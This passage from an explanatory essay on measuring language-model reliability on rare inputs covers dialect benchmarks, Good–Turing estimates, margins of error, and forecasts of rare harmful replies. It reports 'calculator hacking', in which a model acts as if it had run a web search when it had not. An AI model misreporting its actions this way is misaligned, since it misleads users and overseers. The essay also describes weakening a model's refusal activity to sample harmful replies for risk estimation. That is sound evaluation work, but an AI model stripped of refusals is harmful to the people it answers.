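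If 6% of the questions changed meaning, that could explain a good part of a 7-point drop, though some of those errors may have arisen when the questions were converted back. Changes in meaning could matter most in the humanities, where a question may depend on the exact words of a quoted source. A tester who uses a model for conversion should have speakers of the dialect check every question on which the tested model's answer changes, and a sample of the others.

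Lin and colleagues' other objection to model conversion is that the converter may share the weakness under test. A model that writes AAVE by inserting a few familiar features into standard sentences will produce text that similar models handle easily. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, found some support for this. They gave excerpts from recorded conversations to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini and asked for the next turn. The models used less AAVE than the human speakers, and their replies were relatively uniform.

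### Starting from what people wrote

The most natural source of dialect text is what speakers wrote for their own purposes, but it is hard to use in reasoning tests because it doesn't come with correct answers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) therefore tested whether models judged the sentiment of a post consistently. It used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 AAVE tweets into standard English and then back into AAVE. Six open models labelled all three versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

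The translation back into AAVE rewords the original post without changing its dialect, so it can serve as the control that ReDial lacks. The paper reports how often all three versions received the same label, and how often the standard version's label matched when the two AAVE versions had the same label. Dividing the first share by the second estimates how often the two AAVE versions received the same label. The estimate is approximate because the second share comes from a subset of posts that speakers had judged natural.

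| Model | Label changed from AAVE to standard English | Label changed from AAVE to reworded AAVE (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.1% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.6% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 20.5% | 8% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 22.0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 50.9% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.2% | 47% |

For the first four models, changing the dialect altered the label far more often than rewording the text in the same dialect did. This is good evidence that dialect has an effect, particularly because the reworded AAVE had been translated twice and the standard version only once. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B have the largest changes in the first column, but their labels changed almost as often when the dialect stayed the same. Without this control, they would seem the most affected by dialect.

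Llama-3.1-70B's perplexity on AAVE in these tweets was 67.7, compared with 15.5 on standard English, a much wider gap than in ReDial. Part of the gap probably arises because Gemini translated all of the tweets into standard English, and models tend to write predictable text. Comparing people's AAVE with a model's standard English therefore overstates how rare the dialect is.

### Newer models and other dialects

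Models have improved since ReDial, and o1's small loss suggests that reasoning models handle dialect better than GPT-4o did. Current models can recognise AAVE. In De Timmerman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on identified AAVE features in conversation with an F1 score of 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the features with few false alarms.

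*DialectLLM* (2026) reports poorer results for a wider range of Englishes, including Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English. It scored 17 models on identifying dialects and writing in them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.7, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about 0.33. *DialectLLM* also argues that a model can't reliably understand a request if it can't tell which dialect the user is speaking. This seems too strong, since a pharmacist can answer a Nigerian customer's question without knowing whether the customer is from Nigeria or Ghana.

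Some dialects contain many words that language models can't define. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the dialect of the German city of Mainz. Average accuracy was 4.24%, and the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached only 6.27%. The same models defined English words with 86.89% accuracy, so they could do the task, though standard German words would have been a closer control.

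AAVE and the Mainz dialect are both under-represented in training text, but the tests based on them measure different abilities. ReDial's AAVE versions mostly put common words into less familiar grammar and phrasing, while the Mainz test covered only vocabulary. A good score on one is therefore little reason to expect a good score on the other. None of these newer studies measured how accurately a 2026 flagship model reasons in dialect, so they can't show how much of ReDial's gap remains.

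### Fair service to a group

A developer can use a dialect test to support a claim about fairness, such as that a model answers AAVE speakers as accurately as other users. The test is more useful for this purpose because AAVE has many speakers, so even a 3-point drop in accuracy would affect many users. The developer doesn't need to know whether rarity, grammar or tokenisation causes the drop, since users get worse answers in any case.

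Testing the claim still requires the standard-English rewrite. Ordinary users of standard English don't type benchmark questions word for word, so they don't benefit from a model's memory of them. A fair comparison would have two groups of people ask the same thing in their own words. The choice of writers also matters, because older speakers, or those with less schooling, might phrase the questions quite differently. Of ReDial's 13 writers, 11 gave their details; all 11 were aged 23 to 35 with university degrees, and nine were men.

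A claim about the whole tail needs much more evidence than dialect tests provide. In the earlier two-by-two table, rewriting a question in dialect changes its wording from common to rare, relative to the training text, but keeps its content the same. ReDial's questions are about duck eggs and school trips in both the standard and dialect versions. A model could do equally well on both versions and still fail on rare content such as nitisinone, or on other kinds of rare wording.

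Developers can also improve a dialect score without improving performance on other rare inputs. The tweet study calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on AAVE and on standard English, then added a small amount of that difference while the model was running. With this adjustment, Phi-4 gave both versions of a test post the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%. None of the six models' scores on MMLU or GSM8K changed by more than 2.5 points. The adjustment was calculated only from pairs of AAVE and standard English sentences, so there is no reason to expect it to help with the dialect of Mainz or a question about a rare disease.

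## From test scores to a claim about deployment

If a model answers 80% of rare test queries correctly, its developer still doesn't know how often the product will fail. To estimate that, the developer also needs to know how much of the traffic is rare and how far the 80% could be off by chance. Judging the overall risk also requires knowing how serious each failure would be.

Software reliability engineers call the distribution of tasks a system receives in use its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of tasks from this profile without failing. The definition assumes that tasks are independent, so it doesn't fit a long conversation or an agent's session, where one mistake can cause others.

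A tail test oversamples rare groups, so its mix of inputs usually differs greatly from the operational profile. The developer therefore has to estimate each group's share of real queries and weight its score by that share.

### How much of the traffic is of an unseen kind

Some future queries will be unlike anything in the log, so the developer can't count them directly. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, gets around this by counting the kinds of query that appear exactly once. If $n$ is the number of logged queries and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once, then

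$$P(\text{next query is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a product has a log of 100,000 queries, and clustering them by intent leaves 12,000 clusters with only one query each. About 12% of new queries will then be of kinds that the log doesn't contain.

This works because the next query to arrive, if it comes from the same source, is in almost the same position as a query removed at random from the log. The removed query has a 12% chance of having no others of its kind in the rest of the log, since 12,000 of the 100,000 queries are alone in their clusters. The next query therefore also has about a 12% chance of being new.

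*Forking* (2026), which applies the estimate to the text that follows a given context in training data, gives the exact relationship. If kind $y$ has probability $p_y$, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y (1-p_y)^n$$

Each term on the right is the probability that none of $n$ queries is of kind $y$ and the next one is, so the sum is the probability that the next query is of a new kind. The left side is the average share of once-seen kinds in a log of $n+1$ queries rather than $n$, but the extra query doesn't matter when $n$ is 100,000.

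Chance error in the estimate is small for a log of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate from $n$ independent samples is within

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true value. For 100,000 queries and 95% confidence, this comes to 1.6 percentage points, or a range of 10.4% to 13.6%. The guarantee holds for any distribution of kinds, so the usual error is probably smaller.

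The choice of clustering matters more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that grouping texts by surface form separates paraphrases, which inflates the number of kinds seen once. "Should I take ibuprofen with food?" and "Is it best to have ibuprofen with a meal?" have the same intent, but software that compares wording might count them as two kinds. If half of the 12,000 lone queries were paraphrases of queries in larger clusters, the estimate would fall from 12% to 6%. A coarser clustering that put all questions about medicines together would also lower the estimate.

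Clio and other tools that absorb or delete small clusters can't supply the count. HDBSCAN can, but counting each item it leaves out as its own kind could make the count too high. In the study of AI agents' posts, this method would have put the share of unseen kinds at about 50%.

Repeated queries also distort the estimate. If one user asks about nitisinone three times, that kind of query no longer counts as seen once, even though only one person asked about it. Keeping one query per user for each intent would avoid this.

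The basic formula covers only the next query. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to predict how many new items would appear if a tester kept querying a model, extrapolating from 100,000 queries to 10 million. A developer could use the same method to predict how many new kinds of request a growing product will receive, but extrapolating that far depends heavily on the smoothing.

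### Weighting the scores

Suppose the developer tests the model on 500 of the once-seen queries and it answers 80% correctly. On a sample from the rest of the log, which this example treats as common, it answers 95% correctly. The expected accuracy across all traffic is

$$0.88 \times 95\% + 0.12 \times 80\% = 93.2\%$$

An average of 93.2% is close to the score on common queries and hides the 15-point gap. It can rise while the score on rare queries falls. If the next version of the model scored 96.5% on common queries and 70% on rare ones, the average would rise to 93.3%.

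The average also describes few individual users. Someone with a rare disease may ask mostly rare questions. If errors are independent, the chance of getting ten correct answers is 60% for a user who asks ten common questions and 11% for a user who asks ten rare ones.

Some failures can also do more harm than others. The table assumes that an error on a rare query does ten times as much harm as one on a common query, perhaps because the user has fewer ways to check the answer.

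| | Common queries | Rare queries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| Assumed cost per error | 1 | 10 | |
| Total cost | 44 | 240 | 284 |

Rare queries make up 12% of the traffic, 35% of the errors and 85% of the harm. The last figure depends on a judgement about how much worse an error on a rare query is than one on a common query. People will disagree about that, so the developer should publish the error rates for rare and common queries separately and let readers apply their own weighting.

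All these figures assume that queries in once-seen clusters resemble future queries of unseen kinds. The argument about removing a query from the log supports this assumption only if the tester samples the once-seen clusters at random and future traffic comes from the same source. A new product feature or a major news event would break the second condition. The assumption also fails if engineers have used the log to fix the model's mistakes, because the model may have improved on once-seen queries but not on unseen ones.

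Cleaning the data causes a similar problem. If reviewers throw out 40% of the once-seen queries as junk or unanswerable, the 80% score applies to about 7% of the traffic. The developer has no score for the discarded queries, which make up another 5% of the traffic and which users will still send.

### How precise the scores are

With $n$ independent test inputs and an observed accuracy of $\hat p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

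$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 tail queries, the margin of error is 3.5 points, so the true figure is plausibly between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 queries. The weighted average looks much more precise because the tail's 3.5-point margin contributes only 0.4 points to it. A developer could therefore report the average with a narrow margin and still know little about the tail.

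The 15-point gap between the common and long-tail scores is less certain than either score. If the common sample also had 500 queries, its margin of error would be 1.9 points, and the margin of error for the gap would be 4.0 points.

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent inputs. If the 500 queries were five rewordings of each of 100 questions, and the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would be no more informative than one with 100 queries, and the margin would be 7.8 points.

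Tests with matched inputs, such as the common and rare versions in the three-condition design, allow a more sensitive comparison. Here are invented results for 500 pairs:

| | Rare version right | Rare version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Common version right** | 395 | 30 |
| **Common version wrong** | 12 | 63 |

The model scores 85.0% on the common versions and 81.4% on the rare ones, a gap of 3.6 points. McNemar's test ignores the 458 pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. If rarity had no effect, each of the other 42 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs favouring the common version and $c$ favouring the rare one, the test statistic is

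$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{42} = 7.7$$

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap. The gap is 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the same two scores had come from separate sets of 500 questions, the margin would have been 4.6 points and the result would have been inconclusive. Matching the questions reduces the margin because a question that is hard for other reasons tends to be hard in both versions.

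When few pairs disagree, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Lu and colleagues found a difference of three questions for DeepSeek-V3 on choosing a tool. Even if only three pairs disagreed and all favoured common wording, three coin tosses would land the same way 25% of the time.

Their mathematics result, a split of about 59 problems to none, is practically impossible by chance. But McNemar's test can only rule out chance, so other explanations remain possible.

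### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so serious that the developer hopes to see none, such as advice that could kill a patient. Suppose the model gives no dangerous answers to the 500 rare queries. If its true rate of dangerous answers is $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^{500}$. That probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.6%, so the test can't rule out rates below that. The general form is known as the rule of three:

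$$\text{95\% upper limit} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the product receives ten million queries, 1.2 million of them will be rare by the earlier estimate. A rate of 0.6% would mean 7,200 dangerous answers. To bring the upper limit down to ten, the developer would have to test 360,000 rare queries without a failure.

To get a best guess rather than an upper limit, researchers often add a small correction so that the estimated rate isn't zero when no failures are observed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, where $K$ is the number of failures in $N$ trials. For no failures in 500, this gives 0.1%, or about 1,200 dangerous answers. A report should also give the upper limit, because the data are compatible with six times as many.

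Measuring a very low rate takes even more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million trials.

On mathematics problems built from templates, failures were concentrated on a few inputs. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. A sampling method that uses this pattern learns which values cause failures, tests those more often, and gives their results less weight to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model calls than uniform sampling for the same precision.

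The correction works because the researchers chose the probability of every input themselves. Nobody knows the probability of each possible user query, so a developer would have to estimate it from logs, and the estimates for rare kinds of query would be uncertain. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, where a developer would most want an estimate.

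### Rare outputs on ordinary inputs

A common question can cause harm even if dangerous replies to it are very rare, because many people ask it. Suppose users ask an assistant a million times whether to take ibuprofen with food, and 1 reply in 100,000 is dangerous. They ask the same question about nitisinone 100 times, and 1 reply in 5 is dangerous. The assistant then gives 10 dangerous replies about ibuprofen and 20 about nitisinone.

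A tail test can reveal the nitisinone problem if the question is asked a few times, but even asking about ibuprofen 500 times would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a dangerous reply. Finding problems like the first requires testing more kinds of input, while finding problems like the second requires collecting many more replies to each input.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, using the most probable token at every step, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each, at least one reply was harmful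 for 74.0% of the requests.

To avoid generating 10,000 replies per request, they used importance sampling. They first made an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusing. The unsafe version produces harmful replies often, so a few hundred samples contain plenty. They then multiplied each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe one:

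$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $c$ is the request, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the unsafe version's replies, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For example, if 30% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and the original model is on average 3,000 times less likely to produce them, the estimate is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000.

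The unsafe version has to stay close to the original. If it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never produce, nearly all the weights will be tiny and the estimate will depend on one or two samples. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the two models' predictions, or let the unsafe version write only the start of a reply, and searched for the settings with the least error.

Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute-force sampling and generally matched its results. However, 10,000 samples can't verify a probability far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which brute force found nothing, so the smallest published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, have not been independently checked.

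The experiments don't show how often ordinary questions lead to harm. Besides the harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for flattery and 20 to test for invented facts, because typical safe questions produced too few failures to measure. The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge the replies. The researchers tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

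They also found that wording strongly affects these small probabilities. They had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. That result isn't typical, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful replies sooner. A developer who repeats one wording thousands of times can get a precise estimate for that wording and still badly misjudge the risk from the same request in other wordings.

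### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Testing on a random sample of real traffic avoids the need for weighting, because the sample already has the right mix of common and rare inputs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how often that fault would occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had started using this method in its safety reviews.

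Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against the actual rates. Across three GPT-5-series releases, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

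That error came mostly from differences between the test software and the real product. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked were a smaller problem. On GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a fault's rate changed by at least half.

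Random sampling still misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Kim and colleagues do with templates.

Developers can also extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produces no bad replies, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others. The method uses the trend among the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a larger deployment.

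They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten queries with the highest scores. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, theory about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

$$Q(n) \approx \alpha \ln n + \beta$$

They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts that it will keep shrinking by a third:

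| Queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | −6 | −4 | −2.67 | −1.78 |
| Worst query's probability | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude models from 2024 with queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

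The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than this suggests. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In many of these misses, the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny, since the researchers were mostly predicting the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies and looked for a key ingredient or technique, and the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

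The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in these experiments because one model generated all the queries from a fixed prompt. Real users change what they ask, and people who want dangerous information adapt to the model's refusals. The forecast also assumes that the extreme scores follow a straight line, and it depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate.

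Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has checked, and a new kind of query that appears once in a million could easily depart from the trend.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without assuming a straight line. They estimated the share $F(\tau)$ of test queries whose risk is at most some level $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds that level is then $1 - F(\tau)^n$. For example, if 99.9% of queries are at or below that level, 1,000 new ones have a 63% chance of including one above it.

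Their forecasts closely matched the results on held-back queries. But they split their 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them. With 25 rewordings of each request, nearly every request must have appeared in both sets. The test is good evidence that the forecasts hold for new wordings of the same requests, but it doesn't show that they hold for new requests.

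A precise probability can also be calculated over prompts unlike those users send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies. The prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a random mapping, so each had a known probability, but probably few resembled real queries. The results varied substantially with the model that supplied the tokens. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

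### What a report should state

To interpret a tail score, a reader needs to know how the tester produced it. The table lists the necessary details and gives them for the invented product.

| Detail | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose inputs, from what period, after what filtering | 100,000 random queries to one product in March |
| Rarity measure | The rule, with any clustering software and settings | Number of queries in the same intent cluster |
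| Cut-off | Where "rare" begins | One query in the cluster |
| Controls | What the tester held constant between common and rare inputs | Nothing |
| Sample size | Distinct inputs in each group, replies per input, margins of error | 500 rare and 500 common, one reply each |
| Weights | Each group's share of traffic and the source of the estimate | 12% rare, by Good–Turing |

The developer of this product can claim that the assistant answers about 80% of queries of unseen kinds correctly, give or take 3.5 points, and that such queries make up about 12% of traffic. The developer needs no controls to support that claim, but would need them to claim that the model fails because these queries are rare.

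The report should also define what counts as a failure and explain who or what judged the answers. If refusals count as failures, an assistant that declines the nitisinone question gets the same score as one that invents a dose.
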